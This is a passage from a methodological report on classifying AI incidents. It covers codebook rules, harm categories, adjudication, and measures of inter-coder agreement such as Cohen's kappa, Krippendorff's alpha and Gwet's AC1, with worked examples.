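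Campaigns create a risk of double counting. Atherton and McGregor allow one record for a whole disinformation campaign and another for an event within it if that event has, say, its own victim or consequence. This helps people find cases, but if a campaign has one record and three of its deepfakes have their own, anyone who counts rows will get four incidents. The editors link such records as "related incidents", a label they also use for events that merely share a company or a lawsuit. A "part of" field would let analysts remove the duplicates.

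### What coders may treat as evidence

A strict codebook lets coders record only what the sources state. Coders will agree more often, but they will leave many fields empty. A looser codebook lets them fill in more fields by inference, but those entries will partly reflect the coders' own expectations.

CSET let coders infer more in some fields than in others, which seems right. According to the instructions on the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, coders recording a system's data inputs may add one that the incident report doesn't mention if it probably contributed to the harm. They need clear evidence to mark discrimination, and may not mark it "based on expectation alone". Coders can safely infer that a self-driving car used video, but if they inferred that a disputed arrest was racist, they would build their assumptions into the statistic that people later use to test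 those assumptions.

Atherton and McGregor similarly forbid editors to guess a system's developer from its visual style or popularity. Without that rule, editors would assign many of the unattributed cases to the maker of the best-known chatbot, and a ranking of developers would partly reflect how well known each one is.

Coders should also save the passage they relied on. Those who use GMF, the taxonomy of technical failures, record their reasons for each label along with snippets of the reports. A reviewer can then see whether two coders read the same sentence differently or relied on different sentences.

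### One code or several

Jiao and colleagues gave each of their 1,331 child-related incidents one primary failure mode. The counts for the four groups of failure modes (779, 297, 196 and 59) therefore add up to the total, which makes percentages easy to calculate and explain.

They allowed only one individual-level harm per incident, so secondary harms are left out of the totals. In one of their cases, a fourteen-year-old died by suicide after months of conversation with a companion chatbot. They coded the harm as loss of life, which belongs under physical harm. The failure mode, overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design, reflects the psychological side of the case, but the total for psychological harm doesn't include the case.

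If coders can assign several codes, both harms are recorded but the totals overlap. CSET's chart of the grounds on which people were treated differently shows that 43 incidents in the AI Incident Database involved race and 21 involved sex. Because an incident can involve both, these could be anywhere from 43 to 64 separate incidents. Coders also differ in how many codes they tend to assign. A coder who lists every conceivable harm will disagree with one who lists only the obvious harm, even if both understand the definitions the same way.

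Capping the number of harms coded per incident is a compromise. In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded at most two harms for each of 499 incidents. When an incident had more, they kept the two most severe, judged by how many people were affected and how great the harm could be. The drawback is that a minor harm goes unrecorded when it accompanies two worse ones. If incidents became more serious, for example, recorded privacy violations could fall even if just as many occurred.

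For a scheme with about ten harm types, the best option is probably a yes-or-no question for each type plus one field for the main harm. The questions make coders consider every type, and the main-harm field gives analysts totals that add up. Asking about each of AIAAIC's 69 specific harms would take too long.

### Actual and potential harm

*Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) describes a self-driving car that runs a red light because low sun stops it from detecting the signal. Under CSET's scheme, this is a harm event if the car hits a pedestrian, a near miss if the pedestrian jumps clear at the last second, and a harm issue that isn't imminent if the junction is empty. An engineer would want to count all three because the fault is the same, while a hospital would want to count only the first. It's therefore better to include all three and use a field to record which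 kind each one is.

For near misses, the rules also need to cover what prevented the harm. Atherton and McGregor require that it be independent of the system. An event counts as a near harm if a worker cuts the power to a dangerous robot, but usually not if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. This requirement affects the thousands of Omnilert alerts in Baltimore County, most of which never led to a call to the police. Atherton and McGregor's definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so the staff who cancel alerts seem to count as a safeguard within the system. On that reading, routine cancellations stay out of the database (author's judgement).

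The distinction between actual and potential harm works less well for intangible harm. CSET's coders disagreed more often about whether such harm had occurred. In one incident, a Scottish football club's automated camera kept mistaking an official's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed the play. Some people would call that a disappointment and others emotional distress. CSET decided not to separate actual from potential intangible harm, partly because news reports seldom had enough detail.

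When Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether harm had occurred, they imagined the worst case and coded it as true. For example, when a chatbot persuaded someone to have a dog put down, they assumed the decision was wrong. This keeps serious possibilities in the data, but the totals mix harms that happened with harms the coders imagined, and two coders may imagine different things. Jiao and colleagues used a separate worst-case flag, which is safer because readers can leave out the flagged cases.

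### Which category wins

If a case fits two categories and the codebook allows only one, coders need a rule for choosing between them. "Choose the most relevant" is the easiest rule to write but the least useful, because coders disagree about which category is most relevant. "Choose the most proximal cause" is more specific, but the Kenwood case shows that coders can still disagree about which cause is most proximal. Choosing the most severe harm raises the count for physical injury and lowers the counts for all other categories.

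A fixed order of priority, such as "if a child is sexually exploited, always use that category", should give the most consistent results, but it also builds the designer's priorities into the data. Categories near the bottom of the list look small partly because any case that also fits a higher category is counted there instead, so the order should appear next to any published totals.

The best tie-break rules depend on a fact. Jiao and colleagues list exposure to toxic content under two headings, psychological harm (62 cases) and representation and dignity (17 cases). One of their worked cases suggests how to separate such headings. In Almendralejo, Spain, students used an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. Jiao and colleagues coded the harm under representation because it lay in how others saw the girls, who had never used the app themselves. A coder can usually tell from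 a news report whether the child used the app or was depicted in the images.

Sometimes it's better to let coders apply more than one category than to make them break a tie. Atherton and McGregor treat misuse, failure and security as overlapping ways to look at an incident. If an attacker tricks a support chatbot into handing over an account, the incident fits at least two of them, and a coder who had to pick one would needlessly lose information.

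### "Other", "unclear" and empty fields

Coders should use "other" when they know what happened and no category fits, and "not enough information" when they can't tell. A codebook should keep the two separate because many cases under "other" suggest that the taxonomy needs a new category, while many under "not enough information" suggest that the sources are poor.

A rule that files unknown cases under a real category inflates that category's count. Under CSET's first taxonomy, the AI Incident Database lists 46 incidents of negligible severity and 16 of unclear severity. If coders had treated "unclear" as "negligible", the count of negligible incidents would have been 62, about a third higher. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which uses a language model to rate incidents on 13 types of harm, has a similar problem. Its lowest level, "negligible", also includes incidents with no reported harm of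 that type. MIT discloses this, but nobody can use that level to count minor harms.

Missing codes also change percentages. Jiao and colleagues couldn't assign an individual-level harm to 112 incidents, so they kept these in the data but left them out of the totals for individual-level harms. The 475 cases of harm to representation and dignity are 36% of all incidents but 39% of those with a code.

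Atherton and McGregor want editors to remove "unknown" from the fields that name developers and victims because it distorts totals. That makes sense for names, since an "unknown developer" could top a ranking, but deleting "unknown" from categories of harm would hide how much is missing. CSET's instructions handle uncertainty inconsistently. Coders write "unclear" if they can't identify an AI method but leave the field empty if they are unsure about the input data. An empty field might mean that the coder didn't know or that nobody had filled it in. It's safer to have separate codes for "other", "not enough information" and "not applicable", and to keep empty fields for cases nobody has coded yet.

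### From pilot coding to adjudication

In *pilot coding*, two or more people apply a draft codebook to a small, varied set of cases and rewrite whatever confuses them. This catches mistakes that the designers no longer notice. For example, CSET's instructions, as published by the AI Incident Database, include a question on whether developers tested a system in operational conditions. Coders should answer "yes" if the test took place in *controlled* conditions, but three sentences later they should answer "no" in the same case, probably because someone pasted text from the previous question. CSET's coders may have worked from a correct version, but a pilot coder using this one would not have known which answer to give for the first laboratory test.

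Coders then train on cases that will not be part of the agreement test. Li and colleagues used a random 10% of their incidents, or about 50. During training, coders tend to settle difficult points in conversation. They should write these decisions into the codebook, because otherwise a newcomer with the same codebook will get different results.

The designers then finalize the text, and the coders work independently, which researchers often call blind coding. They shouldn't see codes from each other, an earlier coder or a language model. If a definition has to change halfway through, someone must recode the earlier cases it affects.

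Researchers have to measure agreement before the coders discuss their differences. Suppose two coders agree on 70 of 100 cases, then talk through the other 30 and settle them all. They would now agree on all 100 even if the codebook were terrible. The initial 70% is the useful figure because it suggests what will happen when someone applies the codebook alone, though it still needs a correction for chance. Discussion also doesn't guarantee the right answer, since the more senior or stubborn coder may win.

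Jiao and colleagues measured agreement at the right point, but only on a random 150 incidents. Two people had independently coded every incident after the pilot, so agreement could have been measured on nearly all of the data. A sample of 150 would contain only about five of the 47 incidents in which the main failure was a model making things up, too few to show whether coders can recognise that category. Li and colleagues coded independently after training and met periodically to resolve every disagreement, but their description of the procedure includes no measure of agreement. Coders also learn each other's views in such meetings, so agreement on later batches is a weaker test of the written rules than agreement on the first.

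*Adjudication* is the step that produces a final code from conflicting ones. The coders can reach a consensus or let a third person decide. Using a third person reduces the social pressure but relies on one person's reading. Either way, the coders should keep the original codes and write down the reason for each decision. If the reason would apply to other cases, it belongs in the next version of the codebook. If the evidence supports both readings, as with 7.3 and 5.1 in the Kenwood case, marking the code as contested is more honest than choosing one.

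### The CSET project, 2022 to 2024

CSET's project is one of the best-documented attempts to code AI incidents by hand. It used the same procedure as CSET's first taxonomy, with two independent annotators, peer review and random checks. According to the repository that CSET (2023) opened for the taxonomy and later updated, CSET coded nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024, or about 12 a month, including the time spent developing the taxonomy. CSET then stopped, without giving a reason in the repository. Paeth and colleagues counted only 214 incidents in 2024, perhaps because CSET had not yet published some of the codes.

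CSET had coders answer a series of narrower questions before they assigned an overall level of harm. Coders first answered eight questions about the setting, such as whether the system could affect physical objects and whether the event was only a test. They then decided whether there was tangible harm, whether an AI system was involved, whether its behaviour was directly linked to the harm and whether someone could in principle identify the victim. If two coders chose different levels of harm, their earlier answers would show where they had diverged. Paeth and colleagues report that the questions about the setting reduced the variation between coders but didn't eliminate it, partly because coders bring different cultural and personal experience.

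The published description covers the procedure but gives no agreement figure. Peer review may have improved the final codes, but they can't show how often the two annotators disagreed beforehand. The AI Incident Database has a separate page for "Annotator-1", which suggests that it stored individual coders' answers. If a second coder's answers also survive, and both sets date from before the review, someone could still calculate agreement.

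### The AIAAIC rounds of early 2024

The AIAAIC group did nearly the reverse, collecting many annotations on few incidents. Abercrombie and colleagues describe nine rounds between February and April 2024, in which a volunteer working group produced more than 1,000 annotations on 39 incidents. That is far too few incidents for statistics about AI harm, but collecting many annotations on each is a good way to find unclear definitions.

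The volunteers chose harms from menus in a purpose-built tool that displayed the definitions. The tool then drew a diagram of everyone's choices for each incident and calculated Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement. The group used low values to find where members disagreed. Members compared their answers, read each other's comments and adjusted the taxonomy from week to week.

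The paper's main text gives no alpha values and doesn't list which definitions changed, so readers can't tell how much the rounds helped. Abercrombie and colleagues treated average alpha as a performance indicator and expected it to move towards 1 as the taxonomy improved. But alpha can also rise because the same volunteers have learned how their colleagues think, or because the latest incidents were easier. To rule out these explanations, the group would need to give the final definitions and some unused incidents to new coders.

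Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that nobody outside their group had tested the AIAAIC taxonomy. Li and colleagues have since come closest to doing so, but they first merged it with another taxonomy and added a category for privacy and security, then revised the result as they coded. They ended with 41 harms in 12 categories, compared with 69 in nine in the original. Their work shows that outsiders find the AIAAIC taxonomy a useful starting point, but not whether they would apply the original consistently. No test of that seems to have been published.

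### A sample entry for malicious and improper use

Jiao and colleagues found some of their lowest agreement on the boundary between malicious use and improper use. The entry below, written for this report, illustrates how a codebook could handle that boundary.

| Part of the entry | Text |
|---|---|
| Question | Was the harm part of what the user was trying to do? |
| Malicious use | The user knowingly used the AI system to deceive, exploit, threaten or degrade someone else. The user need not have wanted to cause distress. |
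| Include | Cloning a voice to obtain money. Making sexual images of a classmate without consent, even as a joke. |
| Exclude | Self-harm. Cheating on schoolwork with no other victim. Clearly labelled parody. |
| Improper use | The user was careless, broke the rules or used the system for something it wasn't meant for, but harming someone else was not part of the aim. |
| Include | Filing a chatbot's invented legal citations without checking them. Sleeping while a driver-assistance system steers. |
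| Exclude | Normal use that follows the provider's instructions. Consider a technical or design failure instead. |
| Evidence | An admission, an official finding or a detailed account of what the user did. Don't infer intent from how bad the outcome was. |
| Tie-breaks | 1. Judge the people who operated the system, not those who later shared its output. 2. If several people operated it, one malicious user is enough. 3. If the evidence supports both readings, choose "not enough information about intent". |

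The Almendralejo case counts as malicious under this entry, as it did in Jiao and colleagues' coding. The students intended to make the images, and making them without consent was itself degrading, even if they meant it as a prank. If the entry required a wish to hurt, coders would have to guess the students' motives.

The rules exclude schoolwork because a student who submits a chatbot's essay is knowingly deceiving a teacher, so a coder who followed the definition literally would put that student in the same category as someone who clones voices to commit fraud. Pilot coding would probably reveal more cases like this, and each would need its own line in the rules.

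The second tie-break makes the malicious total larger, which is defensible if the count is meant to guide policing but less so if it's meant to guide user training. The third makes both totals smaller and shows how many cases are uncertain. With 60 malicious cases, 30 improper ones and 10 of unknown intent, an analyst can report that malicious use accounts for between 60% and 70% of the total.

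## Calculating agreement between coders

The simplest measure of agreement between two coders is *percent agreement*, the share of incidents to which they independently gave the same code. It is easy to understand, but it overstates their reliability when one answer is much more common than the others. If a category covers 5% of incidents, a coder who answers "no" every time without reading the files will agree with a careful coder on 95% of them.

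Most other measures try to remove the agreement that chance alone would produce. They share one formula, in which *A* is the observed agreement and *E* is the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (*A* − *E*) ÷ (1 − *E*)

The result is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that. The measures use different definitions of chance.

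### Kappa, alpha and AC1

**Cohen's kappa** measures agreement between two coders. *E* is the agreement we would expect if each coder assigned incidents at random but used each category as often as they really did. It is the sum, over all categories, of one coder's share of incidents in that category times the other's. If coder A says "yes" to 30% of incidents and coder B to 20%, *E* is 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.62. If they agree on 81% of incidents, kappa is (0.81 − 0.62) ÷ (1 − 0.62) = 0.5.

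**Krippendorff's alpha** uses disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is the probability that two codes drawn at random from the pooled codes of all the coders will differ. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability* (Krippendorff, 2011) gives an example in which two people judge ten items as 0 or 1. They disagree on four items, so the observed disagreement is 0.4. The pool contains fourteen 0s and six 1s, so two random draws differ with probability 2 × 14 × 6 ÷ (20 × 19) = 0.442. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.4 ÷ 0.442, or about 0.10. The coders agree on 60% of the items, which is barely better than the 56% expected by chance.

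Alpha works with any number of coders, even when some codes are missing, because it uses only pairs of codes for the same incident. It excludes incidents that only one person coded. Alpha is therefore convenient for volunteer projects like AIAAIC's, where not everyone codes everything.

Kappa and alpha usually give similar values for two coders, but they can diverge if one coder uses a category much more than the other. Suppose two coders both say "yes" to 30 of 100 incidents, both say "no" to 30, and disagree on the other 40. If each coder says "yes" to 20 of the disputed incidents, kappa is 0.20. If coder A says "yes" to all 40, kappa rises to 0.31, although A is clearly applying a looser rule than B. Alpha is 0.20 in both cases. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) treats this rise in kappa as a serious flaw, because a consistent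 difference between coders is evidence of unreliability.

**Gwet's AC1** starts from the idea that coders guess only on some incidents. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a coder who is sure gives the right code and a coder who is unsure flips a coin. Nobody can observe how often coders guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly they use the categories. An even split suggests a lot of guessing, and a lopsided one suggests little. For a yes-or-no category in which the coders' average share of "yes" codes is *p*, this gives:

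*E* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

With *q* categories, *E* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over all of them, divided by *q* − 1.

### Two tables with 94% agreement

Suppose two coders decide whether each of 200 incidents belongs in a rare category, then do the same for a common category.

| | Rare category | Common category |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 4 | 94 |
| Only coder A says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only coder B says yes | 6 | 6 |
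| Both say no | 184 | 94 |
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

For the rare category, each coder says "yes" to 10 of the 200 incidents, or 5%. Kappa's chance agreement is 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.905) ÷ 0.095 = 0.37. AC1's chance agreement is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so AC1 is (0.94 − 0.095) ÷ 0.905 = 0.93. For the common category, both formulas give a chance agreement of 0.5, so kappa and AC1 are equal.

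Gaps this large also occur in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in 11.8% of cases, and their answers gave a kappa of 0.411 and an AC1 of 0.846. Kappa is 0 if one coder never varies their answer, which happened in parts of *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms. If both coders give every incident the same code, kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero, as *ragR* (2026) points out.

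### Is the low kappa a paradox?

Many researchers call this result the "kappa paradox" because kappa is low even though the coders nearly always agree. Gwet illustrates it with 125 people whom two raters sorted into "+" and "−". Both raters chose "+" for 118 people, and they disagreed about the other seven. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but their kappa is slightly below zero. Gwet thinks these raters should score highly, and their AC1 is 0.94.

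The best argument on this side is that kappa can change when the coders' skill doesn't. Suppose two coders each classify about 97% of incidents correctly, whether or not the incidents belong in the category, and their errors are independent. They will agree on about 94% of incidents however common the category is. Their results will match the left-hand column of the table if the category is rare, and the right-hand column if half the incidents belong in it (author's calculation). Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, therefore recommend a measure such as AC1 whenever one of two outcomes makes up more than 60% of cases.

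Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, reply that kappa works as it should, because 94% agreement is less impressive when nearly every answer is "no" and agreement is easy. They also show that the quantity Gwet subtracts, 2*p*(1 − *p*), is the probability that two independent coders with the same answer frequencies would *disagree*. This quantity shrinks as a category becomes rarer, even though chance agreement becomes more likely.

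For the rare category, AC1 hardly distinguishes real agreement from chance. It would still be about 0.90 if both coders picked their ten incidents at random, and 0.89 if they picked ten each with no overlap (author's calculation). The observed 0.93 is only slightly higher than coders would get without reading the incidents. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) reports a simulation in which annotators who applied each label at random 20% of the time had an average AC1 of 0.53.

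Gwet also reports simulations in which AC1 is much less biased than kappa. But Vach and Gerke note that the "true" reliability in those simulations comes from the same model that produced AC1, in which coders are either sure or guessing at random, so AC1 would be expected to land closer to that value.

Both sides have the arithmetic right, but they disagree about whether the measure should describe the coders or the category. The 97%-accurate coders are good coders, but in the rare table only about four of the 200 incidents truly belong to the category, so about six of the ten that each coder picked don't. Each coder's list is therefore a bad one for reading or counting the rare incidents, and kappa's value of 0.37 rightly reflects that. For AI incident data, where the most worrying categories are often the rarest, kappa or alpha is the better main measure.

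Reporting two simpler figures would prevent much of the argument. *Positive agreement* is the share of "yes" codes from either coder that the other matched, which is 8 of 20 here, or 40%. *Negative agreement* is the same for "no" codes, 368 of 380, or 97%. Together, these figures show that the coders can recognise incidents outside the category but can't reliably find those inside it.

### Severity scales

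On a scale from minor to severe, confusing neighbouring levels matters less than confusing the two ends. *Weighted kappa* gives partial credit for near misses. For a scale with *k* levels, the usual weights for codes *i* and *j* are:

- linear: 1 − |*i* − *j*| ÷ (*k* − 1)
- quadratic: 1 − [(*i* − *j*) ÷ (*k* − 1)]²

On a three-level scale, a disagreement of one level counts as half agreement with linear weights and three-quarters agreement with quadratic weights. A disagreement of two levels counts as no agreement with either.

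Suppose two coders rate the same 100 incidents, and each rates 40 as minor, 20 as moderate and 40 as severe. They disagree on 20 incidents. Unweighted kappa is 0.69 regardless of how far apart their ratings are on those 20. With quadratic weights, kappa is 0.88 if every disagreement is between neighbouring levels and 0.50 if every one is between minor and severe. With linear weights, the values are 0.79 and 0.58. Because the weights affect the result so much, researchers should choose them before they see the data.

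Alpha has a version for ordered scales too, and AC1's weighted version is called AC2. In an example from Hayes and Krippendorff, five people rated how competitive 40 newspaper articles made an election candidate sound. Treating the four possible ratings as unrelated categories gave an alpha of 0.48, and treating them as an ordered scale gave 0.76. The ratings were the same, so a rise in alpha that comes from switching to the ordered version isn't evidence of better coding.

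"Unclear" has no position on a severity scale, so it's best to measure agreement on whether the severity is clear, and then calculate a weighted measure of agreement for the incidents that both coders rated.

### Several codes for one incident

Coders who may record several harms for an incident can partly agree. Suppose coder A records psychological harm and a rights violation for the Kenwood false alarm, and coder B records only the rights violation. Counting this as complete disagreement would understate their agreement, so analysts measure the distance between the two sets of codes.

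| Measure | Calculation | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | Harms that both chose ÷ harms that either chose | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 |
| MASI | Jaccard × ⅔ if one set contains the other, or × ⅓ if they only overlap | 0.33 |
| Hamming, 7 harm types | Types on which they match, including those neither chose | 6 ÷ 7 = 0.86 |
| Hamming, 69 specific harms | The same, with a longer list | 68 ÷ 69 = 0.99 |

None of these figures allows for chance, but an analyst can use the corresponding distance (1 minus the similarity) in the formula for alpha.

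Hamming similarity rises with the length of the list because it counts every harm that neither coder chose as agreement. Menzner and Leidner show how large this effect can be with an example in which three annotators coded four sentences for 31 types of media bias. Average agreement was 91%, and AC1 was 0.90. The annotators never used 20 of the 31 types, and AC1 falls to 0.65 when those types are excluded. A coefficient very close to alpha is 0.23 with or without them.

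Whether shared omissions should count as agreement depends on how the coders worked. If they answered a yes-or-no question about each harm type, a shared "no" is a decision both coders made and should count, and it is clearest to report kappa or alpha separately for each type. If they picked harms from a long menu, they probably never considered most of it, so Jaccard or MASI is more suitable because both ignore harms that neither coder picked.

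### Nested categories

In a scheme with levels, such as MIT's domains and subdomains, researchers should measure agreement at each level, because two coders who choose 7.1 and 7.3 for the same incident agree on the domain but not the subdomain. Suppose coders match on the domain for 85 of 100 incidents and on the subdomain for 60. The domain codes are fairly safe to publish, but the coders chose different subdomains for 25 of the 85 incidents (29%) where they agreed on the domain.

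Merging categories into broader ones never lowers percent agreement, but it can lower kappa, because it also raises chance agreement. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2023) presents a form of kappa that covers several codes per item and nested categories in a single number. This number is useful for comparing codebooks but less useful for deciding which level to publish, because it can't show where coders disagree.

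### Where the cut-offs come from

The most popular labels for kappa come from a 1977 paper by Landis and Koch. They called values up to 0.20 "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". They wanted consistent terms for discussing a single example, in which two neurologists diagnosed multiple sclerosis. They admitted that the divisions were arbitrary, and no study had shown that data with a kappa of 0.61 lead to sounder conclusions than data with a kappa of 0.59.

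Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He says researchers can rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.80, but should draw only tentative conclusions from data between 0.667 and 0.80. He and his colleagues adopted these cut-offs for a study of television violence in the late 1960s, and other content analysts took them up. They are sensible, but still a convention. ATLAS.ti's *Sample Size and Decision Rules* also lists 0.90 as a possible minimum.

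Bland writes in *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* that how large kappa should be depends on what people will do with the codes. An alpha of 0.70 may be fine for choosing which incidents to read first, but it's much too low for a regulator who wants to name the company with the most rights violations.

The labels are especially misleading when researchers apply them to AC1, which is usually higher than kappa. A team can get a better label by reporting AC1 instead of kappa, without coding any more reliably. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013) compared the two measures on diagnoses of personality disorders. For one pair of raters, kappa was 0.565 and AC1 was 0.757, so agreement on the same diagnoses was "moderate" by kappa and "substantial" by AC1. In the rare category above, the coders' agreement would be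 "fair" by kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1.

### How many incidents a test needs

A coefficient from a sample needs a confidence interval. Both tables above have 200 incidents, but the 95% interval for kappa is 0.81 to 0.95 for the common category and 0.09 to 0.65 for the rare one (author's calculation, with a standard formula that Gwet reproduces). Kappa for the rare category would have been 0.58 if the coders had agreed on two more of the rare incidents, and 0.16 if they had agreed on two fewer.

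In small samples, the standard variance formula can make kappa look more precise than it is. In Gwet's simulations with 20 cases, 95% of them in one category, the formula gave only about a fifth of the true variance on average. With 100 cases, it was nearly right.

Hayes and Krippendorff prefer *bootstrapping*, in which a computer draws thousands of random samples from the coders' paired judgements and recalculates alpha for each. In their election example, alpha is 0.76, with an interval from 0.71 to 0.81. They also estimate the probability that the true alpha is below a chosen minimum, which is about 1% for a minimum of 0.70 and 95% for a minimum of 0.80. This is more informative than testing whether agreement is better than chance, because even poor coding usually passes that test.

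A random sample of 150, like the one Jiao and colleagues used, will contain on average 7.5 incidents from a category that covers 5% of the data, but it could easily contain as few as 3 or as many as 13. If it contains eight and the second coder recognises four, the true recognition rate could be anywhere from 16% to 84%.

Estimating kappa to within ±0.1 would take about 90 incidents if coders behaved as in the common table and about 1,600 if they behaved as in the rare one (author's calculation). A stricter rule of thumb from ATLAS.ti is that each code should be common enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. For a 5% category, that means 2,000 incidents, which is more than many AI databases have.

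An option that takes less work is to oversample likely members of the rare category, as in dual classification. If the researchers then forget to weight the results, the rare category is treated as a common one, and the two tables above show how much that can raise kappa with no change in the coders' skill.

### Good overall agreement can hide a bad category

Suppose the same 200 incidents go into three categories: fraud, discrimination, and AI systems pursuing their own goals.

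| | B: fraud | B: discrimination | B: own goals | A's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: fraud | 96 | 4 | 4 | 104 |
| A: discrimination | 4 | 80 | 2 | 86 |
| A: own goals | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10 |
| B's total | 104 | 86 | 10 | 200 |

The coders agree on 90% of incidents, and overall kappa is 0.82, above even Krippendorff's higher cut-off. When each category is compared with all the others combined, kappa is 0.84 for fraud and 0.88 for discrimination, but only 0.37 for own goals, which has exactly the same numbers as the rare category above.

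Menzner and Leidner show why this happens. An overall coefficient of this kind is an average of the results for each category, weighted in proportion to *p*(1 − *p*). Here the own-goals category gets about 9% of the weight, so the overall figure would hardly change even if the coders failed completely on that category. The 0.82 mostly reflects agreement about fraud and discrimination, so it would be weak evidence in a report on loss of control.

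Pooling coders can also hide differences between pairs. In *Economic Policy Uncertainty Index for Poland* (2026), three people coded newspaper articles in pairs, with 40 articles per pair. Pooled kappa was 0.74, but one pair had 0.47 and another 0.90. The intervals are wide, from 0.16 to 0.73 for the weakest pair, so some of the gap may be luck. Still, the pooled figure alone wouldn't show that one pair needed a closer look.

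### When coders agree on the wrong answer

*Reliability* means that different coders would produce the same codes, while *validity* means that the codes capture what they are supposed to capture. James (2026) warns in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement. For example, if a codebook told coders to record unclear severity as "negligible", two coders who followed it would agree perfectly and be wrong about the same incidents. Coders can also agree on a wrong code because they read the same mistaken news story.

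Even when an agreement table is compiled honestly, the same numbers can arise when very different numbers of incidents belong in the category. Coders who are each right 97% of the time would produce the rare table if about 4 incidents belonged. Coders who never include a wrong incident but miss 60% of the right ones would also produce it if 25 belonged (author's calculation, assuming independent errors). A team can't tell these cases apart with any agreement statistic, so it needs outside evidence to correct its counts.

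That evidence could be official investigations or court findings for a sample of incidents, or codes from specialists who did not help write the codebook. Codes that the original coders settled by discussion are weaker evidence, because the coders may share a misunderstanding.

Low agreement doesn't always mean bad coding. The evidence on Kenwood supports both 5.1 and 7.3, so a codebook that required everyone to choose 7.3 would raise agreement without making 7.3 any more correct.

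### What to include in a reliability report

A reader should be able to recalculate the main figures and judge whether they apply to new incidents. That takes the following:

- **The codebook**: its version, the full list of categories, and whether coders could choose more than one.
- **The coders**: how many there were, how they trained, whether they worked independently, and whether any of them helped to write the codebook.
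- **The incidents**: how many each pair coded, how the team selected them, and whether coders had already seen them in training.
- **The timing**: confirmation that the figures come from before the coders discussed their disagreements.
- **The raw table** of one coder's codes against the other's, or the counts of both, one only and neither for each category.
- **The measure**: percent agreement, plus a chance-corrected coefficient that the team chose in advance, with any weights or distances. If the team adds AC1, it should report it alongside kappa or alpha.
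- **Results for each category**, with how common the category is and the positive and negative agreement.
- **Confidence intervals** and the method used to calculate them.
- **Missing and unclear codes**: how many there were and how the calculation treated them.
- **Validity**: any comparison with outside evidence, and the incidents that remained contested.

The raw table is the most valuable item because a reader who distrusts the team's choice of coefficient can use it to calculate another in a few minutes.

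## How well human coders have agreed

Few teams have measured how often people agree when they classify AI risks, harms or incidents, and in most of the tests the coders had helped write the categories. Researchers in medicine, psychiatry and accident investigation have measured agreement between coders for decades, and their results give some idea of what to expect.

### The child-related incidents

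In the most useful test so far, two members of Jiao and colleagues' team independently coded a random sample of 150 child-related incidents. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.73 for harm categories and 0.67 for failure modes. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for the worst-case flag, a yes-or-no code for incidents whose reports didn't confirm that the harm had fully happened.

The coders chose different harm categories for about a fifth of the incidents and different failure modes for about 27%, or 41 of the 150 (author's calculation, assuming that the sample had the same mix of codes as the full dataset). Jiao and colleagues treat every finding that depends on failure modes as provisional. This seems right because, with 150 incidents, the 95% interval for the failure-mode alpha runs from roughly 0.58 to 0.76 (author's calculation), so the true value could easily lie below Krippendorff's lower cut-off of 0.667.

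The coders had most trouble separating improper use from malicious use, and violations of contextual norms from governance noncompliance. Violating contextual norms means deploying a system where it breaks expectations of safety or age-appropriateness, as when Snap added a chatbot to an app with many young teenagers. As an example of governance noncompliance, the US Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Amazon in 2023 for keeping children's voice recordings after parents had asked the company to delete them. Many incidents could fit both categories, since a company that ignores children's needs may well break child-protection rules too.

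This boundary affects the study's main ranking. Norm violation is the largest failure mode, with 398 incidents to governance noncompliance's 227. If 86 of the 398 belonged under governance, the order would reverse. But both modes are in the deployment failure family, and improper and malicious use are both in the misuse family. Totals for the four families are therefore probably safer to quote than those for single failure modes, although Jiao and colleagues don't report agreement at the family level.

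They also give no agreement figure for the finer harm types. The dataset has 316 cases of sexualization and 131 of sexual exploitation, but an alpha for the broad categories doesn't measure whether coders can tell those two apart.

### Other tests on AI incidents and harms

Several teams have tested categories for how AI systems fail. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) sorts 695 incidents by what broke down between an AI agent and the people around it. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) covers software that combines several AI components, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) covers faults in the services that run AI models. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) has six classes for incidents linked to measurement failures.

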